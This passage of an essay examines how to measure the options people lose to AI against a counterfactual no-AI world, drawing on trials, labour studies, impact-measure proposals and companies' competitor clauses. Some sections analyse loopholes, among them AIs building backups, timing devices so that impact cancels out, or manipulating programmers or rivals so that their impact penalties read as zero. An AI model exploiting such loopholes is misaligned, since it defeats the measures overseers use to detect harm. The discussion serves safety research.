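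However, we can't count losses by pairing single futures at random. Suppose an AI changes nothing, so the futures with and without it have the same distribution. If we draw one future from each and count only the cases where the reference does better, the average "loss" after fifty years is 0.08 and keeps growing. Comparing only the averages avoids this false loss but misses gambles. An AI that leaves people with either 0.90 or 0.30, at even odds, has the same average as the reference, 0.60.

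The comparison by position that helped with Parfit's problem helps here too. We line up the possible futures in each distribution from worst to best and compare those of equal rank:

$$\text{lost options} = \int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{reference}}(p) - Q_{\text{actual}}(p),\; 0\big)\, dp$$

Here $Q(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the futures fall below, so $Q(0.1)$ is the cutoff for the worst tenth. The measure now gives no loss for the AI that changes nothing and a loss of about 0.1 for the gamble.

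This reply works well against chaos, and reasonably well against free choices if people behave more regularly in large groups than individually. It doesn't solve the problem of the antecedent. A failed signal may lead to one reasonably definite spread of futures, and a ban to another. But combining the ban, the war and the dead end into one distribution requires estimating how likely each would be without advanced AI. Elster's dilemma applies to that question too, and changing those probabilities can change the verdict.

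### Losses that every reference world agrees on

A more cautious reply does without the weights and counts an option as lost only if it is lost compared with every admissible no-AI world. This is close to Stalnaker's later treatment of Bizet and Verdi, where a statement is true only if it holds however we break the tie. For a set $W$ of admissible worlds, the loss for goal $g$ is

$$\max\Big(\min_{w \in W} V_g(w) - V_g(\text{actual world}),\; 0\Big)$$

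With invented values for the year 2075, each an average over many possible futures, the three histories might give:

| Goal | Ban | War | Dead end | Actual | Loss under all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting out a government | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Starting a business | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Getting a serious illness treated | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

People have lost much of their ability to vote out a government, whichever history we compare with. For starting a business, the result depends on the history, since the actual world is better than the one after a war but worse than the other two. The formula records this mixed result as zero, which doesn't mean that people lost nothing. An AI could treat this zero as a reason to ask someone before going further.

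The result depends on which worlds count as admissible. If we leave out the war, the loss for voting rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and a loss of 0.2 appears for starting a business. The worst world in the set always determines the answer, so anyone who wants an AI to look harmless has a reason to add terrible ones. Elster's requirement filters out some of these. Each world should branch off through a named event that was possible at the time, and nothing else should change without a cause. A war can pass this test, though, so choosing which worlds to admit still takes judgment.

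Time weakens the verdicts even when everyone agrees on the event. In the earlier example of the city, the futures that could follow a single failed signal spread out year by year. If we treat each of them as an admissible world but set aside the worst 5 percent, so that a few freak disasters don't decide everything, the lowest remaining value falls steadily:

| Years since the signal | Lowest reference value | Loss if the actual value is 0.50 | Loss if the actual value is 0.10 |
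| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.27 |

A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 counts as a loss in the first few years but not after twenty, because by then it might well have happened without AI. A fall to 0.10 still counts after fifty years. So the strict test can still identify the kind of loss that worries people most, where an AI has left them with almost no say in how their city is run.

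A test against the lowest reference value can't detect the harm done by an AI that keeps people just above that value. Such an AI could bring people down from 0.60 to about 0.37 over fifty years, removing more than a third of what they could once achieve, and the test would show no loss in any year. The comparison by position would detect this loss because it uses the whole spread of futures, including the many in which people would have done much better. But it requires a single distribution of futures, which a world without any advanced AI does not provide, though a failed signal may.

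## Can the no-AI world still be estimated once AI is everywhere?

Even if a failed signal leads to a reasonably definite spread of futures, researchers still have to estimate that spread, and every observation after the signal comes from a world where the AI is running. Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a drug or a law by studying people who went without it or records from before it arrived. Both kinds of evidence are already getting weaker for AI.

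### Developers who won't work without AI

A randomized trial gives the clearest answer, because chance decides who goes without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

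In a trial using the AI tools of early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20 percent. People who have just worked both with and without AI can misjudge the difference this badly, so asking people how they would manage without it is a poor substitute for a trial.

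METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took, by about 18 percent for developers from the first trial and 4 percent for new ones, although both results are also consistent with no effect. But METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

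Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 25 percent of the time. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of only 8 percent.

METR is considering several other designs, such as paying people more for a shorter trial or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but it would be even harder to find people willing to risk having to work without AI.

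Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure something narrower than we need. A developer who puts AI aside for an afternoon still has the skills and habits of an AI user. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore estimates something close to the stepwise reference and, like that reference, will overstate how much the AI has helped if people's unaided skills have faded.

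### Continuing a line from before 2023

Records from before AI became common don't have this problem, since nobody's skills had faded yet. Epidemiologists used earlier records in a similar way during the Covid pandemic, estimating excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from previous years. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to the words in 14 million biomedical abstracts.

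For each word, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues calculated the share of biomedical abstracts that contained it in 2021 and in 2022, and extended the trend to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, might already have affected it. The projection estimates how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if scientists had written without AI. "Delves" was 28 times as common that year as projected. From excesses like this, they inferred that scientists had used AI on at least 10 percent of 2024's abstracts. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), raised this minimum to 13.5 percent.

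Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to full papers and used five years of earlier data. Let $q$ be the share of texts that contain a certain word, $p$ the share that would have contained it without AI, and $\beta$ the share of texts that somebody wrote or edited with AI. Since at most all of the AI-assisted texts can contain the word,

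$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, compared with a projected 33 percent. So AI had helped with at least $0.17/0.67$, or about 25 percent, of the abstracts. By combining many such words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89 percent of full papers published that month showed signs of AI.

The minimum depends on the 33 percent, which nobody observed. If "these" would have reached 38 percent without AI, the minimum falls from 25 to 19 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues say their straight-line projections become less reliable further from 2022. Checking the projections against papers written without AI is also getting harder, because only about one paper in nine still shows no sign of AI, and the people who write them may not be typical.

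Simple statistics explains some of this aging. Suppose that a yearly figure scatters around a straight line by 1 percentage point, and that the line would have continued forever without AI. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when we fit the line to data ending in 2022 and extend it.

| Year to estimate | 2-year record | 5-year record | 10-year record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
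| 2025 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2032 | 14.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 2072 | 71.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

A longer record helps a lot, but the table assumes that the trend would have continued unchanged without AI. Words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" show why that assumption is unsafe. Kobak and colleagues found that some pandemic words appeared more than a thousand times as often as projected. If ChatGPT had come out in 2019, the same method would have attributed those words to AI, unless somebody had noticed that they were about a disease. Researchers can usually recognize such events and allow for them over three years, but over fifty years there would be too many, and AI would have helped cause some of them.

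### Two explanations for the missing junior jobs

Comparing people whom AI affects more with people whom it affects less avoids some of this trouble, because a recession or pandemic that hits both groups equally cancels out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with payroll records for several million American workers. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 percent in the less exposed ones. The first group is therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the second ($1 - 0.89/1.10 \approx 0.19$). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

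The less exposed occupations can show how the more exposed ones would have fared without AI only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim this, and they present their figures as description rather than as an estimate of what AI caused. The groups hadn't moved in parallel before, either. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The loss is nearly twice as large measured from that peak as from the level before the pandemic.

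In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that much of the decline in junior hiring comes from remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Using 243 million records of new hires from four countries, Lambert and Schindler estimated how far exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of hires. The table gives their results within firms, in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

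| Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Generative AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Either factor looks like a good explanation on its own, but most of the AI effect disappears when the analysis includes both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on their payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and job advertisements instead.

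Even the date of the break is disputed. Lambert and Schindler put it in late 2022. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, uses the same graph but dates the start to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Its title suggests another complication. If remote work turned junior jobs into tasks that AI could easily take over, some of the damage required both, and holding remote work fixed hides part of AI's effect.

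Education raises the same problem. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed jobs drops from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment is right if graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but wrong if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what they learned at university. More payroll records wouldn't show which is true.

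Other comparisons give different results. According to Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 21,000 firms in which entry-level employment grew 12 percent over two years at those that invested most in AI. But firms that are already expanding can more easily afford AI, so the growth doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

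All of these researchers are studying less than four years of one well-documented part of the economy, and they still disagree about whether young workers would have been much better off without AI. This should lower our expectations for an AI's estimate of what billions of people could have achieved after several decades without AI.

### When AI changes the comparison group

Comparing groups also assumes that AI does not affect the less exposed group. If some people's use of AI affects others, which economists call spillover, the comparison can make a loss look larger or smaller than it is.

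Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. AI eliminates 100 of the exposed jobs, and the people who would have taken them find other work. The exposed group now has 900 people and the other group 1,100, so the exposed group is 18 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the other, even though only 10 percent of the exposed jobs have gone and nobody is unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations, but switching rates wouldn't include graduates who chose a different occupation from the start. Total employment in their youngest group fell by only about 2 percent.

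Spillover can also hide a loss. If AI makes every employer expect faster work, people in both groups may find it harder to get a first job. The gap between the groups will then show only how much more AI hurt one than the other, which is zero if it hurt both equally.

The other methods have the same weakness. Becker and colleagues let developers in the no-AI condition use search engines, some of which include AI. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may pick up the style of language models or deliberately avoid words the models use often. Either way, what someone writes without AI today can differ from what they would have written if nobody had it.

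As more people use AI, fewer non-users are left for comparison. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to the research group Employ America. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which close to 50 percent of American workers used it. The blogger Dubach lists three industry surveys in which 90 to 93 percent of software developers did. The few programmers who still avoid AI probably have unusual reasons, so they tell us little about how the others would work without it.

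Spillover is especially troublesome when measuring the losses that matter most here. If AI gradually takes over the decisions of a national government, every citizen loses influence, including those who have never used AI, so comparing users with non-users would not reveal the loss.

### Replaying history in a simulator

The missing world is easy to produce in a simulation. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes a simulator that can rewind a run to any moment, change one thing and continue. This is the purest form of the failed signal, because the random events are the same in both histories even after the change.

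One of their experiments shows why watching an agent's ordinary behavior isn't enough to tell what it is looking for. An agent was trained in a T-shaped maze where the type of floor always indicated which end held the reward. It went to the correct end in about 99 percent of runs, so it seemed to be looking for the reward. When the researchers left the floor alone and decided at random whether to move the reward to the other end, the agent found it only about half the time, because it was following the floor.

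Researchers can't rerun a society without AI, so they have to simulate it with a model of how people behave. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues did this for systems that choose what people see online. Such a system can keep users engaged by making their tastes easier to satisfy. But tastes also change on their own, so measuring the system's influence requires subtracting the natural shift, the change that would have happened without it. They trained a model of users on records of past behavior, used it to predict how different systems would shift people's preferences, and penalized systems whose predicted shifts strayed too far from the natural one. In simulated tests, this reduced manipulation while keeping users engaged.

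Their approach remains a good template for measuring lost options because it replaces "no influence" with an explicit estimate of what people would have become. Later work by Yang and colleagues on assistants that disempower bystanders also compares simulated histories. But in both cases, the researchers tested the method in worlds they had built, where they could check the answer. A model of real people has to learn from real records, and records of online behavior mostly come from people already influenced by a recommender. Similarly, a model trained on biomedical papers from 2025 would learn how scientists write with AI. It could reproduce the world with AI very accurately and still be wrong about the world without it, and no amount of recent data would reveal the error.

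### What to keep while it is still possible

Researchers should be able to measure how long people take to do a particular task without AI for as long as enough people are willing to try. Estimating what those people could have done if they had never had AI is harder, and depends on having measured their skills before they started using it. For trends in a whole field or labor market, the disputes about young workers suggest that a few years is a realistic limit for precise estimates, even with excellent data. Beyond that, I would trust only large differences.

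A company that plans to install an AI in 200 hospitals could extend this limit cheaply by switching it on in a random order over two years. The hospitals still waiting would provide an estimate of how the others would have fared without it. Since every hospital would eventually get the AI, more of them would probably agree to take part than in METR's trial. The comparison ends when the last hospital switches over, so some hospitals would have to wait longer, though only a few are needed. If hospitals differ in patients' attainable utility with a standard deviation of 0.10, comparing 190 hospitals that have the AI with 10 that don't gives a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a loss of 0.07 or more.

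Besides banning one piece of software, such a group would need some doctors to keep training without AI. If the only medical school in the region stops teaching diagnosis, the ten hospitals will soon be unable to hire anyone who can work without AI, and they will lose the same options as the rest. Patients who wanted the AI would also need to be free to go elsewhere, but those who left might be sicker or better informed than those who stayed, which would bias the comparison again. It would also be wrong to keep an AI-free hospital going if its patients were dying of illnesses that the AI could easily treat.

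Keeping records is less demanding. The most useful records would cover what people can do as well as what they did, because a fall in the number of young programmers doesn't show how many young people could still learn to program if they wanted to. A city could test a random sample of residents every year on finding their way, checking a contract or challenging an official decision without AI. The questions would have to stay the same. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes that the Census Bureau changed its question about firms' use of AI in November 2025, which makes the figures before and after hard to compare. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, which will help future researchers see what happened, but not what would have happened without AI.

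Forecasts could fill part of that gap if people write them down before the AI has had time to influence the evidence. Forecasters could predict how the ten hospitals without AI will do over the next five years, and anyone could check the results. If the predictions were accurate, that would be some reason to trust the same people's forecasts about towns where no comparison group remains. The AI being examined and the company that runs it should have no control over the forecasts, the tests or the choice of hospitals.

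None of this provides a comparison group for a whole country's political life. For that, we would have to rely on projections from old records, and the error in those projections grows every year. After several decades, only a very large loss would still be detectable, such as people losing nearly all say in how their country is run.

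## Which AIs should be imagined away?

Suppose people lose nearly all say in how their country is run, and researchers detect the loss. The company behind the most powerful AI could accept this finding and still claim that its AI caused no loss, because a rival's AI would have left people with just as little say. An instruction to preserve the options people would have "without the superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than any person, doesn't settle whether the company is right. The phrase could mean a world without this AI, where rival AIs keep running, or a world without any advanced AI.

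### One AI, two verdicts

In an example with invented numbers, an index of people's options stands at 100 today. In the world without any advanced AI, it reaches 130 by some later date. In the world without this AI, rivals bring a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with no options. The index still reaches 130 if people escape the catastrophe, so its expected level is 78. This AI lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, but people hand over a good deal of control to it, and the index reaches only 100 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected level with this AI is therefore 90.

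| World | Chance of catastrophe | Index without a catastrophe | Expected index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advanced AI | 0% | 130 | 130 |
| Without this AI | 40% | 130 | 78 |
| With this AI | 10% | 100 | 90 |

The AI has either cost people 40 points or added 12, and neither calculation contains a mistake.

The gain of 12 depends on how dangerous the rivals are. If the actual level stays at 90, the gain disappears once the rivals' chance of causing a catastrophe falls to about 31 percent. At 20 percent, the world without this AI reaches 104, so the AI has left people 14 points worse off even on the reading that favors it. The company therefore benefits from assuming that its competitors are dangerous, and outsiders will find that assumption hard to check.

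The AI also improves things only on average. If we line up the possible futures from worst to best, as before, the AI improves the 30 percent of positions where it averts a catastrophe and lowers the best 60 percent from 130 to 100. A one-sided measure that compares positions counts only the reduction, a loss of 18 points. Whether preventing a likely catastrophe can justify such a loss is a separate question.

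The favorable verdict can be true of every company at once. Suppose there are only two, A and B. Either AI running alone brings the 40 percent risk, but when both run, each helps to contain the other. The expected index is then:

| | B's AI runs | B's AI doesn't run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A's AI runs** | 90 | 78 |
| **A's AI doesn't run** | 78 | 130 |

Each company can truthfully say that its AI adds 12 points, given what the other is doing. Together the two AIs cost people 40.

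An engineer at A who is deciding whether to switch off the AI while B continues should compare 90 with 78. A citizen who wants to know what AI has done to people's options should compare 90 with 130. An instruction to a single AI seems closer to the engineer's question, because the AI can choose only its own actions. But that reading has a problem when something else would take the AI's place.

### When something else takes the AI's place

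People who wanted an AI would still want it after it failed to start. That is the problem behind the footnote in which Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people would probably just try again. Let $V_{\text{on}}$ be what people could attain with the AI running, $V_{\text{off}}$ what they could attain if it never ran, and $r$ the probability that they get it running after a failure. The measured loss is then

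$$V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{on}} = (1-r)\,(V_{\text{off}} - V_{\text{on}})$$

If the two values are 0.50 and 0.80 and people succeed in restarting the AI 95 percent of the time, a real loss of 0.30 is measured as 0.015.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard such attempts by adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, a post by Armstrong about AIs that have no contact but might still cooperate by reasoning about each other. Even if this works, someone still has to decide what counts as the same AI. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy fails, the others can do its work, so no single copy makes much difference. "This AI" therefore has to include at least all the copies, and probably any successor the company would have used instead.

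A comment on Turner's non-obstruction condition extends the problem to a series of similar AIs, each ready to replace the one before it. People's attainable utility would then be almost the same whether the first AI is on or off. The series ends only when the imagined people give up, and after several hundred failures only those who enjoy rebooting computers would still be trying. The AI might then pay special attention to their wishes. The commenter admitted that this could be nonsense.

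Turner replied that the condition needs a reasonable reading. He meant what the designers could achieve with their own power, and when he imagined this, he wasn't tempted to switch on similar AIs. This is a good answer for a person reasoning with the idea. But an AI that forecasts what people would do will predict that they switch on similar AIs, unless it is told to leave that out. That instruction depends partly on a norm about which tools count as people's own.

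AIs can also hide a loss without anyone restarting anything. In a problem that Arbital credits to Armstrong, two AIs share a task, and each would take over the whole task if the other stopped. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same things, so it counts its own impact as close to zero, even though their combined impact is very large.

An AI might create this situation itself by building a backup during its first task. This would look harmless because the two together do only what the AI would have done alone. From the next task onward, neither would appear to have an impact, because the other would have done the same thing in its absence. One could require the AI to count how the backup will affect its later penalties. But Arbital points out that an AI that plans across tasks has other bad options, such as influencing its programmers to give it tasks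 with less impact.

Another argument, from an online discussion of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, concerns what people should plan to do if the AI fails to start. If they switch on an identical AI, nothing changes. If they switch on a different AI that uses the same measure, both can lead to the same bad outcome. For example, if each would destroy the world when run, then each one's reference world is a destroyed world, so destroying the world counts as low impact. People could instead use another safety method. If that method works, they didn't need the low-impact AI, and if it fails, the reference world is again a ruined one.

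Someone suggested waiting a while before the second attempt. The critic answered that if a second AI started three months later, each AI could build a device timed to go off in the fourth month. When it went off, the world would be the same whichever AI had built it.

With a one-sided measure, an AI has no reason to match a ruined world, but also no reason to do better than one. If the first AI leaves people with $v_1$ and its replacement would leave them with $v_2$, the first AI's penalty is $\max(v_2 - v_1, 0)$. The penalty is zero when both values are 0.9 and also when both are 0, because the measure only penalizes an AI for being worse than its replacement.

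Any tolerance makes this worse. Suppose each AI may leave people with as little as 98 percent of what they would have had under its replacement. If a chain of 100 possible replacements ends with no AI running, the first AI may leave people with about 13 percent of what they would have had without AI. Monthly tests allowed the same kind of erosion, but here it can happen on the first day.

### Old letters and locked doors

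Two household cases show why the comparison is hard to repair. In both, a resident has two robots. In the first case, one robot throws out a box of old letters while tidying the attic, and the other would have thrown it out an hour later. In the second, one robot locks the front door and the other locks the back door, so the resident can't get out. The table shows the loss each method assigns to the first robot, or to the pair.

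| Method | Letters (one robot is enough) | Doors (it takes both) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the other robot running | None | Full |
| Imagine the other robot switched off | Full | None |
| Judge both robots together | Full | Full |

The second row corresponds to a repair by Armstrong and Levinstein, who worried that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. Each robot then has to assume that nobody else would have thrown out the letters, but it also assumes that the other door is open.

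Armstrong and Levinstein use this gap deliberately elsewhere in their paper. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. An AI called Alice supplies one and an AI called Bob supplies the other. Each evaluates its actions only in worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still count as low impact. In the real world both are on, and the laser hits. The same method could let two AIs do great damage while each counts as low impact.

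It also depends on the AIs not noticing each other. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if Alice and Bob were robots that could move around, each would see the other working but have to act as if it weren't, and their behavior would probably become undefined. An AI in an economy full of other AIs is constantly in this position. Armstrong and Levinstein call the repair a patch for one problem and don't claim that no others remain.

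Under the test of causation in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the first robot did cause the loss of the letters, just as a robot did when it smashed a vase the cat would have broken anyway. The test doesn't help if both robots set fire to the box at the same moment and either fire alone would have burned everything. If we hold fixed what one robot did, the letters still burn whatever the other does.

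Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, which would seem to excuse both. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

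This gives the right result for the two companies. Both would have to stop for the index to reach 130, so they are jointly responsible for the missing 40 points. In larger cases, there may be more than one smallest group. Suppose there are ten powerful AIs, and any seven of them could take over a government. Any four could have prevented it by refusing, so there are 210 smallest groups. A member also can't work out what to do from a verdict on the group. If only A's AI stops, the index falls from 90 to 78.

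In 2018, Turner tried to assign each effect to the agent that caused it. Comparing the world with one where an AI never acted makes the AI responsible for other people's reactions, and he wanted to avoid that. His rule applies the stepwise reference but counts only effects that actually happen in the end, so a robot that knocks a vase off a table and catches it has done nothing wrong.

Under this rule, an AI is responsible for an effect even if a similar one would have happened anyway, unless the two match in time, manner and object. The robot that threw out the letters would be responsible, since the other robot was an hour behind. But the rule assumes that the AI can predict everyone perfectly. It also leaves a loophole that Turner recognized. An AI that isn't responsible for other agents' choices can threaten or manipulate someone else into doing the damage. If there are several AIs, it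 could do this to a rival AI.

Turner doubted that there was a short solution that avoided value judgments about acceptable influence. He guessed that a better rule might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time, records the difference each makes on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Company A lowers the index from 130 to 78 if it comes first and raises it from 78 to 90 if it comes second, so its share is

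$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(78-130)+(90-78)\big] = -20$$

B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to the full loss of 40. The method also assigns each robot half the loss in both household cases. No single row of the table does this for both cases.

The Shapley value is hard to calculate because it requires a forecast for every combination of companies. Two companies require four imagined worlds, and ten require 1,024, most of them unlike anything that has ever existed. The Shapley value is also better suited to the citizen's question than to the engineer's. A's share of −20 fairly measures its part in the loss, but A would still make things worse by stopping alone.

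### Competitor clauses

AI companies already use the same reasoning in their safety rules. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this commitment with reasoning about a world without Anthropic's latest models. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but judges it likely enough to prepare for.

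Anthropic's policy uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that the company's systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report, not only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total, which is valuable because readers can then consider both judgments.

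In an appendix, Anthropic links delays to what competitors do. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such a case, Anthropic will match their protections or delay until it can. If a competitor introduces one better protection at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

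The second of these commitments fits the table for A and B well. If B stops, A does best by stopping too, so a promise to be careful if everyone else is careful can help both reach 130. But one reckless competitor would release Anthropic from this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the appendix and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, without committing it to do so.

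The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, presented the clause as a response to shifts in the industry.

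The last condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since they can't both stay more protective than the other. It doesn't stop both from drifting toward the standards of a third company that has no such clause. The condition about overall risk has the weakness that Armstrong and Levinstein saw in groups of low-impact AIs. If ten developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each might reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they add 10 points.

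Both clauses drew criticism. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for Anthropic's new approach, defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that earlier versions of the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that the old text clearly presented the commitment as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

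The critic seems right about how most readers would have understood the old text. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. An absolute standard is hard to evade with excuses, but a company held to one is tempted to misjudge its own models, while a company held to a relative standard is tempted to exaggerate the danger from other companies' models.

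Anthropic uses other references elsewhere in the same policy. For weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of Covid, the test in version 3.4 is whether a model can replace a rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Because this reference removes every later model, whoever made it, Anthropic can't excuse a dangerous model by saying that a competitor's later model would have helped the team just as much. People can also describe this world fairly well, because they lived in it.

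The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research doesn't rely on a comparison with a world without advanced AI. Under version 3.4, if progress stays steady or slows, an estimate by Anthropic that it would have been far slower without AI tools isn't enough alone to cross the threshold, because the steady trend might well continue. The company looks instead for progress at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway acceleration. It would be a poor rule for measuring lost options, since the loss can be large even when an index is steady, if the index would otherwise have risen.

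OpenAI's clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Rivals who might have stopped

Competitor clauses treat rivals' behavior as fixed, but it can depend on what the company making the comparison does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race to superintelligence because he thought it would happen without him. If several companies race mainly because the others do, each may be wrong to think that the race would happen without it.

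In the example with two companies, let $q$ be the probability that B would have stopped if A had never built its AI. The expected index without A's AI is then $78 + 52q$, which exceeds the 90 reached with it once $q$ is above about 23 percent. So even when only A's AI is imagined away, a fairly modest chance that B would have stopped turns A's gain into a loss.

The result depends on when the imagined history departs from the real one. If it departs on the day A starts its AI, because a signal fails, B has already built its own AI and will probably carry on. If it departs five years earlier, when A decides not to enter the race, B might have no reason to hurry. The first comparison suits an instruction to the AI, which had no part in A's earlier decision. The second is better for judging the company, which shouldn't be able to use a race it helped to start as an excuse.

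An agreement can change the reference more reliably than one company's restraint. While B's AI runs, A's AI adds 12 points to the index. If A and B agree to stop and B keeps its word, running A's AI anyway would lower the index by 52 points, from 130 to 78, even though its design is the same. This gives A a reason to want no agreement, because its record looks better while B is dangerous. To remove that incentive, the reference has to include any agreement that A or its AI prevented.

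Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe what such an agreement between countries would require. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, one country's restraint would mostly just delay the dangerous systems.

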